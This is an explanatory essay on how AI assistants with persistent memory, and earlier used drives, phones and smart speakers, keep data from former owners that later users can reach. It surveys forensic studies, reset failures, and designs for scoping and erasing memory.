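# What AI Assistants with Memory Keep from Their Former Users

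## How assistants remember, and how they pass from one user to another

An AI assistant with persistent memory stores information about its users and uses it in later sessions, so they do not have to repeat themselves. A coding assistant can keep the layout of a project from one week to the next, and a personal assistant can keep a birthday or a diet. This information is stored outside the model's weights, which are numbers that a developer sets during training and that are usually the same for every customer. When people sell devices, leave jobs, share homes or pass on accounts, the assistant may use information it stored for one person to serve another.

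Suppose that Alice has used an assistant for a year. It has stored the name of her blood thinner, the code to her front door, and her habit of rounding costs to the nearest ten dollars when she plans a budget. The same assistant then serves Bob. Alice is now a former user, someone the assistant served before and either no longer serves or is not serving in the present session. Bob is the later user. Alice's medication is private, and anyone who has the door code can use it. Her rounding habit is hardly a secret, but it will cause errors if the assistant applies it to Bob's expense claims, which have to match his receipts to the cent.

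### The memory cycle

Most such assistants run on a large language model (LLM), which by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. Memory is software built around it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes this software as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In simplified notation, each turn of the loop has two parts:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

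M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

Here x is the new input, such as a message. M is the store, and R(M, x) is whatever the software looks up in the store for that input. The model π combines these with the current goals g and produces an action a. The second line then updates the store to M′, using the input, the action, its result o and any measure of success r.

No symbol shows whose memory M is, which is harmless with a single user. With two, the designer has to keep a separate store for each or label every record with its owner. Otherwise, a lookup for Bob also searches Alice's records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record with eight fields, including the content, its chain of sources, and its scope, meaning the users, tools and period for which the assistant may use it. According to the paper, most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Such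 a system would store Alice's door code without recording that only she may use it.

Alice's three items probably enter the store in different ways. She asks the assistant to remember the door code. She mentions the medication only in passing, in a question about side effects, and the software saves it. She may never learn that it did. xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, the documentation for a product called Grok Bot, says that a bot decides what to keep without asking first and does not show every save in the chat. The same page tells users to put logins and contact details in a separate vault, advice that presumably extends to door codes.

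An assistant can learn the rounding habit without being told about it. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The records of those three corrections are episodic memory. The system may use them to form a semantic memory, a general statement that the user prefers the day before the month. It may also keep procedural memory, which consists of reusable skills and plans. Alice's corrections could become a preference ("rounds costs to ten") or a step in a saved budgeting routine. Du adds that most systems need an explicit prompt or a rule to trigger this consolidation.

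When Bob types a request, the software compares it with the stored records, often by turning both into lists of numbers and picking the closest matches. It then adds those matches to the text that the model reads. If Bob asks which painkiller to buy, the record of Alice's blood thinner is a close match, and if he wants to let a plumber in, the record of the door code is a close match. Any spreadsheet of costs may bring up the record about rounding.

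The response is a separate step, and a record that reaches it may have no effect. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether a memory system can recall a preference and whether it acts on that preference in a task. In one example, the agent remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. In Bob's case, the medication might not affect the answer, or it might lead the assistant to steer him away from ibuprofen without saying why. The door code would be visible in the response, while the rounding would show up only as slightly wrong totals. Asking the assistant what it has stored is therefore an incomplete check, even where a product lists its sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that ChatGPT's list may omit some of the factors that shaped a reply.

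Forgetting is also part of the cycle, but researchers have studied it less. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing. Only 66 dealt with forgetting, and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad record caused. These counts don't include all research, and they don't cover products, which may do better or worse.

### Where a trace can sit

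Some of what Alice leaves behind may be on the device itself. rabbit (2024), the maker of a handheld AI assistant called the r1, disclosed that its devices had been logging their spoken replies to their own storage. If an r1 had read Alice's door code aloud, the code would have been in that log. A buyer could have reached the log by jailbreaking the device, which means breaking the maker's software locks. Whoever holds a device can erase its storage, normally with a factory reset, which is meant to return the device to its state before first use. The r1 did not have a factory reset at launch. Even a reset can leave data behind. Giese and Noubir recovered passwords and access tokens from the flash memory of an Echo Dot smart speaker that had been reset.

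The r1 logs also contained an account link, the registration that ties a device or agent to a person's online account. An account link can give access to all three of Alice's items even if it contains none of them. rabbit said the pairing data on the device could be used to trigger actions, such as ordering food, and to read the owner's online journal. Anyone who extracted that data could have done the same, although the company had no indication that anyone had. Alice can usually remove such a link in her account settings, and the company can limit what the link allows. rabbit did so in July 2024, when it removed the pairing data's access to the journal and stopped logging that data.

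Raw conversation records (recordings, transcripts and chats) are mostly stored on the provider's servers. Anyone logged in to the account can read them, as can some of the provider's staff. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, people review an extremely small sample of customers' interactions with its voice assistant, Alexa. The account holder can ask the provider to erase the records, but the provider decides how quickly to do so. While a request is in progress, Alexa may still use the data to personalise its answers.

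A derived copy is a summary, profile, search index entry or learned procedure made from an original record. Alice cannot easily inspect summaries, profiles and index entries in full. ChatGPT shows its users a memory summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details. Saved memories are stored separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory. Alice also has to clean up files and connected apps separately. She can erase most of this if she knows where to look and visits each place. However, Ding and colleagues note that in many agent designs, deletion edits the main store but leaves the content in summaries and index entries.

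Du points out that summaries lose rare details with every round of compression. So a running summary may drop a door code that Alice gave once but keep a habit that she showed every month.

Learned procedures, or skills, also derive from earlier records. A skill is often plain text or code, so whoever manages the agent's skills can usually open it, and can delete it. Alice may not be that person, and she might not recognise her own contribution, because a budgeting routine with a rounding step need not mention her. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system may compile one skill from several past runs. If those runs came from several people, removing Alice's part means rewriting the skill.

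Conversations can also shape the model's weights if the provider trains on them, although weights are not persistent memory in the sense used here. Nobody can read weights like a file, but the conversations' influence may appear in the model's answers to every customer, not only Bob. Only someone who controls the model can change the weights, either by training again or by unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data without rebuilding the model from scratch. If Alice deletes her conversations, their influence on the weights may remain. Amazon states that it may continue using systems trained on a customer's data after deleting the data.

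### Residual data and residual knowledge

Residual data are stored records of a former user that somebody can still read or recover. Residual knowledge is anything learned from a former user that still affects the assistant's answers or actions, whether or not the original record survives. The two often occur together, as when a saved note about Alice's medication affects the advice that Bob gets, but either can occur without the other.

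Suppose Alice deletes every chat in which she corrected a budget, along with the saved preference. A search for her name finds nothing, but the budgeting routine that grew out of those chats still contains the instruction to round. Bob then uses the routine and submits a claim for $240 when his receipts total $237.60. This is cross-user contamination, in which reusing something that was valid only for a former user harms a later user's results. An old log file on a resold r1 is the opposite case, because the record remains and a determined buyer could read it, but it doesn't affect the device's answers.

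Some experimental evidence supports the idea that effects outlive their sources. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues of an agent that built new skills out of old ones over several rounds. Some of the early skills were harmful. Removing them recovered little of the lost performance, because the agent was still using skills built from them. When the researchers removed those skills too, performance recovered further, but not completely. The study concerned harmful skills within one agent rather than one person's habits reaching another, so it applies to Alice and Bob only by analogy. It does suggest that removing the rounding would require a record of every routine built from it.

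### Routes from Alice to Bob

Most obviously, an owner can sell the assistant or give it away. Alice means to pass on the device, but she may also pass on its memory of her, depending on what it stored and whether she cleared it, and she may not think about either. rabbit illustrated the risk with a customer who starts using an r1 on 1 June and sells it on 3 June, leaving behind the pairing data and a reply about the weather in San Francisco.

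An inherited or reassigned account passes on far more, since whoever gets the login also gets the chats, saved memories and account links. An heir may receive all this without the former user having decided anything. An employer can also gain control over memories from an employee's personal account. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* explains that merging a personal ChatGPT account into a company workspace irreversibly moves all its conversations and memories there. The employee chooses to merge, and the memories stay tied to that employee's account, so the merger alone does not show them to a colleague. But the workspace's owner can then switch memory off for everyone, which deletes the members' saved memories.

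When a job changes hands, people usually plan the transfer of the work but give much less thought to everything around it. According to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*, when someone leaves an organisation that uses the Claude assistant, colleagues keep the projects that person shared with them but cannot open the private ones. They also lose access to the person's chats, though the organisation's primary owner can still get these through data exports.

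In a shared household there may be no handover. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* describes how the adults of a home can use one Alexa account through separate profiles. Two such adults, Alice and Bob, take turns, perhaps within the same minute, and each is a former user while the other is speaking. Keeping what the assistant remembers about each of them separate then depends on the software matching each request to the right profile.

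The last route is an agent that a team deliberately shares. Anthropic offers a version of Claude that works in a team's Slack channels and keeps its notes by channel, not by person. Anyone in a channel can read and change that channel's notes. In a public channel, Claude can also save notes that it will read in every other channel of the workspace, while one-to-one conversations stay separate. Alice might post her door code in a channel so that a colleague can feed her cat. If the agent saves it, Bob can ask for it months later, even though nobody chose to share the code permanently.

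Companies differ in what they let pass from one user to another. xAI's Team Bots learn for a whole team, and an owner or manager approves what they learn from teammates. xAI also lets a user give away a copy of a bot without its conversation history or logins. According to OpenAI, members of a workspace in ChatGPT's business version cannot transfer memories to one another. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) distinguishes four possible audiences for a lesson: one user with one agent, one user across several agents, one agent across several users, or everyone. A mistake does more harm when it reaches a wider audience. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, makes this point about a shared memory product that the Chinese company Tencent launched in beta, where a single wrong fact can mislead the whole team.

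All these routes leave the same three questions open. The first is what a company can guarantee when Alice presses delete, since traces of her are stored in many places and she can see few of them. The second is what the assistant may keep for Bob as generalised knowledge, meaning lessons that apply beyond any one user and reveal nothing about any one of them. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding procedure that one employee's agent worked out, which may be useful to the next employee, while the first employee's naming preferences may not be. Alice's rounding looks like a personal preference too, but an assistant that has only ever served Alice has little evidence of that. The third is whose consent is needed, because Alice's facts shape the answers Bob gets, and the account may belong to an employer or a relative who never spoke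 to the assistant.

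## What researchers recovered from used drives and phones

People were selling computers with their files still on them long before assistants had memory. In August 1998, Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist, bought ten used machines from a shop. *New Directions in Disk Forensics* (2006) recounts that one was a law firm's old file server with client documents still on it, and that others held mental health records, home finances and the draft of a novel. Since then, Garfinkel and others have bought used drives, memory cards and phones in bulk to count how many still hold a former owner's data. This work concerns only residual data, because a hard drive does nothing with the records on it, but it shows what happens when people rely on a delete command they cannot check.

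### Why deleted files stay on the disk

A disk stores data in small numbered blocks called sectors. The operating system keeps a directory that lists each file's name and the blocks that hold its contents. When someone deletes a file, most systems only mark its entry as deleted and its blocks as free. The contents stay until the system writes something else in the same place. Garfinkel (2004), in *Remembrance of Data Passed*, gives the example of an owner who deletes two secret files and then saves a song. The song overwrites part of the first file, so the disk now holds the song, the rest of the first file and all of the second.

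Formatting a disk creates a new, empty directory and leaves nearly everything else on it unchanged. On a 10 GB drive with 20,044,160 sectors, Garfinkel found that Microsoft's FORMAT command wrote to 21,541 of them, or about 0.11%. FDISK, a command for dividing a drive into partitions, wrote to 2,563, or 0.01%. Garfinkel also bought 20 drives for $5 each from a Silicon Valley shop's warehouse, and nobody had run even FDISK on them. In *Hard-Disk Risk* (2003), Garfinkel describes a man at the shop who said that he ran FDISK on every drive before selling it and that nobody could recover the data afterwards.

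The man had some reason to trust such commands. In his doctoral thesis, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (2005), Garfinkel points out that FORMAT warned users that they would lose all their data. It then ran for many minutes, but spent most of that time reading the blocks to check for faults. Formatting had overwritten the contents of floppy disks in the early 1980s, and Microsoft kept the name and the warning when it adapted the command to hard drives. Windows later changed the command again, and *Is Your Data Gone?* (Diesburg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2015) treats a full format as one that overwrites the files with zeros. A quick format, the usual default, still leaves them recoverable.

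Overwriting is an effective way to erase a drive. Garfinkel wrote in 2003 that nobody had publicly recovered data from a modern hard drive after it had been overwritten even once with random data. He and Abhi Shelat, a fellow graduate student at MIT, found more than 50 programs, some of them free, that claimed to erase data this way.

The two also sorted what can remain on a drive by how hard it is to reach. Ordinary files are level 0. Temporary files, such as a browser's copies of web pages, are level 1. Deleted files that an undelete program can restore are level 2, and loose fragments are level 3. Level 4 covers areas that only the manufacturer's commands can reach, and level 5 is overwritten data, which may be impossible to recover. Anyone can open level 1 files, but many owners don't know they exist. In Garfinkel's collection, 8,262 of the 10,012 distinct GIF images were in browser caches.

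### Garfinkel and Shelat's 158 drives

Starting in late 2000, Garfinkel and Shelat bought 158 used hard drives from eBay, computer shops, salvage companies and swap meets for less than $1,000. They copied each drive block by block and searched the copies. Of the drives, 129 worked. Former owners or sellers had properly wiped 12 of those, or 9%, by writing zeros to every sector. They had made little or no attempt to erase anything on another 28, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*.

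Accounts of the remaining drives disagree. Roberts (2003), in *MIT: Discarded drives yield private info*, reports recoverable data on 117 of the 158 drives, or 74%. That figure seems to count every working drive that hadn't been wiped, since 129 drives worked and 12 of those were wiped. CBS News' *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past* reports that 69 of the 129 working drives had recoverable files and 49 had "significant personal information". Roberts also counts 57 formatted drives that still held old data, while CBS News counts 51 reformatted drives, 19 of which still held old data.

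The lower figures are more plausible. A formatted drive can be truly empty, and Garfinkel later found 22 such drives in a larger collection. His magazine article also reports that between a third and a half of the drives held significant amounts of confidential data. So about half of the working drives had recoverable files, and nearly two in five had significant personal information. Diesburg and colleagues make a separate error by reporting the 12 wiped drives as 12%.

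Some of the contents were sensitive. One drive came from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of transactions, with 2,868 card numbers. Another drive, which someone had reformatted, held 3,722 card numbers. One drive had belonged to a man's employer, and on it the students found his letter to a doctor about his son's cancer treatment. Nisley (2003), in *Recovered Memories*, mentions a drive with 9,500 e-mail messages spanning three years.

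Nisley also reports possible card numbers on 42 drives, but that is an upper limit. The search program looked for strings of digits that fit the pattern of a card number, which other data can match by chance. When Garfinkel ran such a program on a larger set, the most common "card number" appeared on 30 drives and was not a card number. Only seven drives had more than 300 matches.

Garfinkel kept buying drives, and by 2005 he had 236, of which 176 worked. He judged that 33 of the working drives (19%) were properly cleared. Eleven contained only zeros, and 22 were freshly formatted with no older data underneath. Across the drives, 4,548 distinct program files were still visible but only 783 distinct Word documents, 484 of them on just four drives. Garfinkel concluded that former owners had deleted their documents and left the software, and he could recover the deleted documents.

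One drive he bought for $5 appeared to contain only three small system files when plugged in. Yet about 94% of its sectors contained data, including a long list of drug names. He later traced the drive to a mail-order pharmacy as part of a series of interviews with former owners.

The share of clean drives depended heavily on where he shopped. Of the 33 clean drives, 18 came from one dealer and eight from one eBay seller. With a few different purchases, the share could easily have been 5% or 30% instead of 19%.

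### Later purchases

*The 2008 Analysis of Information Remaining on Disks Offered for Sale* (Jones, Dardick and colleagues, 2009) reports one round of a survey that ran every year from 2005 to 2009. Diesburg and colleagues say the series shows steady improvement, with personal data on 30% of the disks at the lowest point. They give the sample as 346 disks over five years, but that is probably one year's sample, because Scientific American's *Why you should be careful when you get rid of a computer* describes 300 disks in what appears to be the 2007 round alone. In that round, former owners or sellers had wiped between 32% and 42% of the disks from the UK, Germany and Australia, but only 19% of the 46 from North America. A change in the mix of countries could therefore be mistaken for a change in how often people wipe their disks.

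In the spring of 2014, Diesburg and colleagues bought 120 USB sticks from eBay and Amazon and also surveyed people who traded in their own. They could analyse 117 of the sticks and found potentially sensitive data on 77. They defined such data broadly, counting full names, faces and even a company's advertising, but they also found tax documents, a company payroll and a middle school's incident reports.

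*Survey of Data remaining on Second Hand Memory Cards in the UK*, by Jones, Angelopoulou and Noriega of the University of Hertfordshire, examined 100 cards that the researchers bought in 2018. Most came from phones and tablets, according to Information Security Buzz, and the researchers ran free recovery software on exact copies. TechRadar's *Two-thirds of second-hand memory cards still contain previous owners' data* reports that former owners had left 36 cards unwiped, formatted 29, deleted the files from two and properly erased 25. The other eight were broken or blank. The researchers could recover data from the formatted cards and the two with deleted files. The data found on the cards included passport scans, contact lists and intimate photos.

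The best evidence on phones comes from US police auctions. For *Blue Is the New Black (Market)* (2023), Richard Roberts, Julio Poveda and colleagues at the University of Maryland bought 228 phones from a website that sells unclaimed and confiscated property for police departments. Without forensic tools, they got into 61 of them: 49 had no lock, 11 had one of the 40 most common PINs or swipe patterns, and one came with its PIN on a sticky note. The phones contained sensitive information about their former owners, the owners' contacts and, in some cases, victims of crime. The former owners often had no chance to erase anything because their phones were lost, stolen or held by police.

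Several other counts come from organizations that benefit if people worry about old devices. Blancco sells erasure software, while Kroll Ontrack and Secure Data Recovery sell data recovery. The National Association for Information Destruction (NAID), whose study Staub (2017) reports in *NAID: personal data abounds on 'wiped' devices*, represents companies that destroy data.

| Study | Devices and source | Method | Result |
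|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2003 | 158 hard drives from eBay, shops, salvage firms and swap meets | Full copies, recovery and search software | Recoverable files on 69 of 129 working drives; 12 wiped |
| Jones and colleagues, apparently 2007, in Scientific American | 300 hard disks from the UK, Germany, Australia and North America | Free recovery software | 19% wiped in North America, 32–42% elsewhere |
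| Diesburg and colleagues, 2015 | 117 USB sticks from eBay and Amazon | Recovery software | Potentially sensitive data on 77 (66%) |
| Jones and colleagues, 2018 | 100 memory cards from eBay, auctions and shops | Full copies, free recovery software | Recoverable data on 67; 25 properly erased |
| Roberts, Poveda and colleagues, 2023 | 228 phones from US police auctions | No forensic tools; common PINs | Access to 61 (27%) |
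| NAID, 2017, in Staub | 258 phones, tablets and hard drives | Analysis by a data security company | Personal information on 40% |
| Blancco, 2016, in Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives Before Selling Them* and BetaNews' *67 percent of used drives for sale contain sensitive data* | 200 hard and solid-state drives | Forensic analysis by the company | Personal information on 67%; 10% securely erased |
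| Kroll Ontrack, in StorageNewsletter's *People Too Often Fail to Properly Erase Personal Data in Used HDDs/SSDs* | 37 hard drives and 27 solid-state drives | Analysis by the company | Traces of data on over half of the hard drives and a third of the solid-state drives |
| Secure Data Recovery, in TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* | 100 hard drives | Recovery by the company, skipping damaged and encrypted drives | Data from 35; 34 wiped |

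The commercial results are not obviously inflated, since Blancco's 67% is close to what the two university teams found on USB sticks and memory cards. The details are less dependable, as Secure Data Recovery's *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* describes a test of 114 drives rather than 100, in which the company recovered data from 42. In both versions, it recovered data from slightly more than half of the undamaged, unencrypted drives.

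The studies in the table all found that, from 2003 onwards, buyers could still recover data from a large share of used storage with ordinary software. The table does not show a trend over time, because the studies cover different kinds of device, and Diesburg and colleagues warn that each team defines "personal" data differently.

### Clearing, purging and destroying the key

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three levels of erasure in its guideline SP 800-88, last revised in September 2025. Clearing a device means using ordinary commands to overwrite every location that a user's software can reach. This defeats the recovery programs that most of these researchers used. Purging, for example with an erase command built into the drive, makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory. Destroying means shredding, melting or otherwise ruining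 the device so that it can't store data again. Deleting files or quick-formatting a drive doesn't reach even the first level.

The difference between clearing and purging matters most for flash memory, the kind in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives. A flash chip generally can't write new data directly over old data. Its controller writes the new version somewhere else and marks the old one for later removal. Until the old version is removed, someone who reads the chip directly may find it. Diesburg and colleagues used only software, so some of the sticks they counted as clean might still have held data that could be read directly from the chips.

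Cryptographic erasure makes data unreadable without the need to find every old copy. The device encrypts everything before storing it, then destroys the key when the data need to be erased. The encrypted data remain on the chip, but they are useless without the key, and a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. Destroying the key takes a moment, however large the drive is, and NIST accepts it as a way of purging data if the encryption is sound.

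This method works only if the device encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the key survives, either in a backup or on the device itself. In 2003, Garfinkel and Shelat recommended building such encryption into drives. Garfinkel acknowledged a personal stake, since he had applied for a patent on a disk encryption technique. Nisley objected that companies often dispose of whole machines, and that encryption does not protect the data on a machine sold with its key intact. The method also covers only data encrypted with that key, so resetting a phone does not erase any copies on a provider's servers.

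### Has encryption made the old results obsolete?

Apple and Google began encrypting phone storage by default in the mid-2010s. A factory reset on such a phone can destroy the key, which should leave a buyer with nothing to recover. Resets were much less reliable on earlier phones. In *Security Analysis of Android Factory Resets* (2015), Laurent Simon and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge tested 21 used Android phones with software from before that change. They recovered Google login tokens from phones after a factory reset. They also found that encryption did not always help, because a flawed reset could leave enough data for an attacker to recover the key.

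The old results are probably out of date for a recent phone that its owner has reset. No study in the table tests that case separately, and NAID's 40% combines phones with tablets and hard drives. But encryption cannot protect a phone that is neither reset nor locked, because the phone decrypts its contents for whoever is holding it. Of the police-auction phones, 49 were in that state. Encrypting a phone's internal storage also doesn't necessarily protect a removable memory card.

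Encryption is less common on used hard drives. Secure Data Recovery found only one encrypted drive among its 100. Many new computers encrypt their drives by default, so the proportion should rise as they reach the second-hand market, but drives can be many years old when their owners sell them.

### What buying drives cannot show

Researchers who buy used drives know what they are looking for and have the software to find it, while most buyers just want storage. Garfinkel knew of only about a dozen documented cases in which someone had bought an old computer and found sensitive data, although he estimated that owners would retire 210 million drives in 2006 alone. He considered three explanations: most drives were clean, such finds were too common to be news, or few people noticed the data. His own purchases rule out the first. He pointed out that a reformatted drive looks as blank as a wiped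 one, which supports the third.

The buyers in the known cases did not need special tools either. In 1997 a woman in Nevada found prescription records for 2,000 pharmacy customers on a used computer. Another buyer paid $15.50 for a BlackBerry, put in a new battery and could read the data of a former Morgan Stanley vice president, who had assumed that removing the old battery would erase it.

An assistant with persistent memory is more like the BlackBerry than the formatted drive, because Bob could come across a mention of Alice's medication without looking for it. That so few discoveries on old drives are known should therefore not reassure her much.

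It is even harder to say how often leftover data leads to harm. Garfinkel wrote in 2003 that there were relatively few known cases of criminals using data from old computers. Nisley suggested that this was because a thief can make far more money by stealing a million card numbers from a poorly defended website than by searching a few hundred drives. But a victim of fraud could rarely trace it to a computer sold years earlier, so the real number could be higher. Blancco's forensics expert warned that leftover data could have "devastating effects" on people's finances, but the company's study counted data on drives and did not check whether anyone had lost money.

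## What used voice assistants and connected devices gave away

A used hard drive reveals its former owner only to someone who searches it. A used smart speaker may also answer questions about that person, because it can have a working link to their account. Giese and Noubir (2021), in *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, studied both risks on the Echo Dot, Amazon's small Alexa speaker. ("IoT" stands for Internet of Things, meaning household products that connect to the internet.)

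### The 86 speakers

Between July 2019 and November 2020, the two researchers, from Northeastern University in Boston, bought 86 used Echo Dots on eBay and at flea markets. They bought 60 in the United States, 16 in Germany and 10 in the Netherlands. Sellers had listed 13 of the American speakers as broken. For comparison, the researchers also bought six refurbished speakers from Amazon and set up six new ones with test accounts.

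Someone who gives up an Echo Dot has to clear the data on its memory chip and also remove the account link, which Amazon keeps on its servers. Doing one does not always do the other. If Alice resets the speaker with its button while it is offline, Amazon does not learn of the reset and keeps the link. If she removes an unplugged speaker in the Alexa app, the link ends but the data stay on the chip. Giese and Noubir therefore distinguished five states:

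| State | Data on the speaker | Account link | What someone else could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not reset | Active | Stored data and the former owner's account |
| 2 | Not reset | Removed | Stored data |
| 3 | Reset | Active | Traces on the chip and, if they can restore the login data, the account |
| 4 | Reset | Removed | Traces on the chip |
| 5 | Never used | Usually none | Usually nothing |

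The last row has an exception. Amazon can link a speaker to the customer's account at purchase, so even an unopened one may connect to that account.

The data belonged to strangers, so the researchers kept no record of who had sold which speaker. They used their own test speakers to learn what the stored data looked like, then wrote a script that checked the purchased speakers for the same kinds of data without extracting owners' names or Wi-Fi passwords. The script did save network names and routers' hardware addresses, which can be enough to locate a home, so the results were not fully anonymous. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers never tested whether a purchased speaker could still open its former owner's account. Their counts therefore combine state 1 with state 2, and state 3 with state 4.

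Former owners had not reset 57 of the 86 speakers, or 66%, according to the paper's table. Another 24 had been reset, and five appeared never to have been used. The paper's text puts the unreset share at 61% and does not explain the difference. That figure may exclude broken speakers, since without them the count is 44 of 73, or 60%. Among working speakers from eBay, sellers had not reset 24 of 38 in the United States, 9 of 16 in Germany and 5 of 10 in the Netherlands. These samples are too small to show a difference between countries.

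All 13 broken speakers still held their data. Most had only a faulty power supply or connector, which stopped the owner from resetting the speaker but did not damage the memory chip. The refurbished speakers held no traces, although they looked unused and may never have contained any.

The researchers also found traces on the speakers that former owners had reset. Their method made this result more likely, because they classed a speaker in setup mode as reset if the script found traces, and as new if it found none and the speaker looked unused. They could therefore have mistaken a fully cleared speaker for a new one. But even if all five "new" speakers were successful resets, 24 of 29 resets would still have left traces.

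### Why Wi-Fi passwords survived a reset

Owners have no easy way to check whether a reset has erased their data. In answers published in Privacy International's *The mystery of the Amazon Echo data*, Amazon said that owners generally cannot see the data an Echo stores locally, but can delete it with a factory reset.

Resets on the Echo Dot failed because flash memory keeps outdated versions of a file for a time. Each block of a flash chip wears out after typically about 100,000 writes, so the controller spreads writes across the whole chip, a technique called wear levelling. It writes one page at a time but can erase only a whole block. On the chip that Giese and Noubir studied most closely, a block had 256 pages and held about 2.3 megabytes, while a file of Wi-Fi settings took up a few hundred bytes. If the owner changes the Wi-Fi password, the old one stays on the chip until the controller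 erases the block.

Every rewrite of a file can leave another copy on the chip. On their own test speakers, the researchers found 22 to 37 complete copies of the file containing the Wi-Fi names and passwords. The copies were scattered across the chip, even though the reset had deleted the part of the storage that holds user data.

The researchers also tested how long such remnants last. They wrote 200 marked files to new chips of the model they had found most often, modified half of the files, and formatted the storage as a reset would. They then wrote random data over it in several rounds, leaving the power on for 15 minutes after each. Marked data survived for a long time, and each modified file left several copies. The software cannot choose which physical pages it overwrites, so overwriting works less well here than on a hard drive. More of the old data disappeared when a chip sat idle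 with the power on for hours, but a seller is more likely to unplug the speaker soon after resetting it.

That experiment covered a single chip model. Liu, Ji and colleagues tested a wider range of products in *How IoT Re-using Threatens Your Sensitive Data*. They planted recognisable strings, such as made-up Wi-Fi passwords, in 33 connected devices, about half of them routers and other network equipment, then tried to erase the data using the methods available to an ordinary owner. At least one method failed on nine devices. Pressing the reset button left data on five, while the reset command in the settings menu left data on only one. One router still held data after a button reset, although the menu command erased everything.

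Liu and colleagues also examined 500 firmware images, the built-in software of such devices. In 66 of them (13%), the reset only deleted files from storage that used wear levelling. Thirty of those 66 relied on the same open-source reset program. The fault is therefore not limited to Amazon, but it is far from universal. Most of the firmware came from network equipment rather than assistants.

### When the speaker answers for its former owner

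Giese and Noubir used their own test speakers to find out what an active account link allows. They moved a speaker to another location and got it back online without setting it up again. When they asked, "Alexa, who am I?", it replied with the name of the account's owner. They could also control the owner's smart-home devices, ask about deliveries, place orders and check a linked calendar or contact list. The owner received no warning by e-mail or in the Alexa app.

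Alexa did not give the owner's address when researchers asked for it directly, but it used the address saved in the account to answer questions about nearby grocery stores and other places. From those answers, the researchers could locate the home to within about 150 metres in city tests.

The researchers had searched their test speakers' chips and found no street address or map coordinates. The location the assistant revealed came from the account on Amazon's servers. A recovered file stays as it was on the day of the sale, and somebody has to find and interpret it. A linked speaker finds the relevant record itself, can use information the former owner adds after the sale, such as a new delivery, and can act on the account. Refusing to answer one direct question also gave little protection, because the address still affected the answers to harmless questions.

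An ordinary buyer is unlikely to find all this by accident. In a new home, an unreset speaker looks for its old Wi-Fi network and reports trouble connecting. The researchers needed the old network's details to get around that. They put the cost of the equipment for reading an unreset speaker at less than $100, so the main obstacles are a lack of skill and motive. It is unknown how many of the 57 unreset speakers could still have given access to an account.

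Asked about the study, Amazon told Gizmodo, a technology news site, that nobody could retrieve account passwords or payment card details from an Echo because the device does not store them. But the speaker can reach the account without the password because it stores a token, a piece of data that proves to Amazon's servers that the owner has already logged in.

For *Started Off Local, Now We're in the Cloud*, Crasselt and Pugliese (2024) bought two Echo Show 15s, large wall displays that run Alexa, and filled one with test data over several months. The token they recovered gave them access to voice requests, calendars, contacts, photos and videos on Amazon's servers. It appeared to expire only when the user logged out. By default, Amazon kept the voice requests indefinitely, while the display deleted its own logs after about three days. For this device, the account provided much more information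 than the chip.

### Spoken replies and maps of rooms

The rabbit r1 was a handheld assistant that logged its spoken replies. Rabbit learned of the risk from second-hand devices on 10 July 2024, and by the next day the r1 had a factory reset option. The company also reduced how much data the device logged. The pairing data could no longer open the owner's journal, but it could still trigger actions.

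Someone who had sold an r1 in June could not use the new reset, because the buyer now had the device. The block on reading the journal did not depend on who had the device, so it could help former owners too. rabbit's notice gives no count of affected devices.

Robot vacuum cleaners can reveal the layout of a home. Tom's Guide's *Giving Away a Smart Home Device?* describes a 2019 talk by Giese about used devices he had bought. The former owner of one vacuum, an Ecovacs Deebot 900, had factory-reset it. Giese still found room maps, parts of log files, Wi-Fi credentials and the hardware address of the owner's router, which he used to locate the home in Germany. He reset the vacuum three more times and could still read much of the data.

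Giese needed no special tools to find the former owner's data on a second vacuum, made by Xiaomi and Roborock. When he set it up as a new user, the phone app displayed maps of the previous home. The former owner had reset only the Wi-Fi settings, which on this model was separate from a full reset. This is closer than the Deebot case to what could happen with an assistant's memory, because Bob would see Alice's data during normal use. Giese also found Wi-Fi credentials on seven of eight used video doorbells. He presented these as examples, and a handful of purchases cannot show how common the problem is.

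### Former owners who could still look in

An account link can also expose the later user. When Giese and Noubir spoke to their relocated Echo Dot, their requests appeared in the linked account's activity log. If Bob used Alice's old speaker while it was still linked to her account, she could read what he had asked.

In June 2019, a man who had sold his Nest Cam Indoor, a Google home security camera, found that he could see inside the buyer's home. He had once connected the camera to a smart-home hub made by another company, Wink. The product-review site Wirecutter reproduced the problem. According to 9to5Mac (2019), the camera had no reset button, so the official way to reset it was to remove it from the owner's Nest account. Wirecutter's testers did that and registered the camera to a new account. The new account showed live video, but the old Wink account kept receiving a still image every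 few seconds.

Google released a fix the day after the story appeared, and Wirecutter's *Buyer Beware* confirms that the fix worked in a new test. The former owner had done everything Google asked and had no reason to suspect that another company's link was still active, and the buyer had even less chance of noticing.

Charles Henderson, who ran a team of security testers at IBM, reports that he could still access his old car through a phone app years after trading it in (Henderson, 2017). He could track its location, sound its horn and unlock it, according to the security company Bitdefender. Digital Trends' *Beware* adds that he had done a factory reset before handing the car over, and that the new owner could not have removed his access without the dealer's help.

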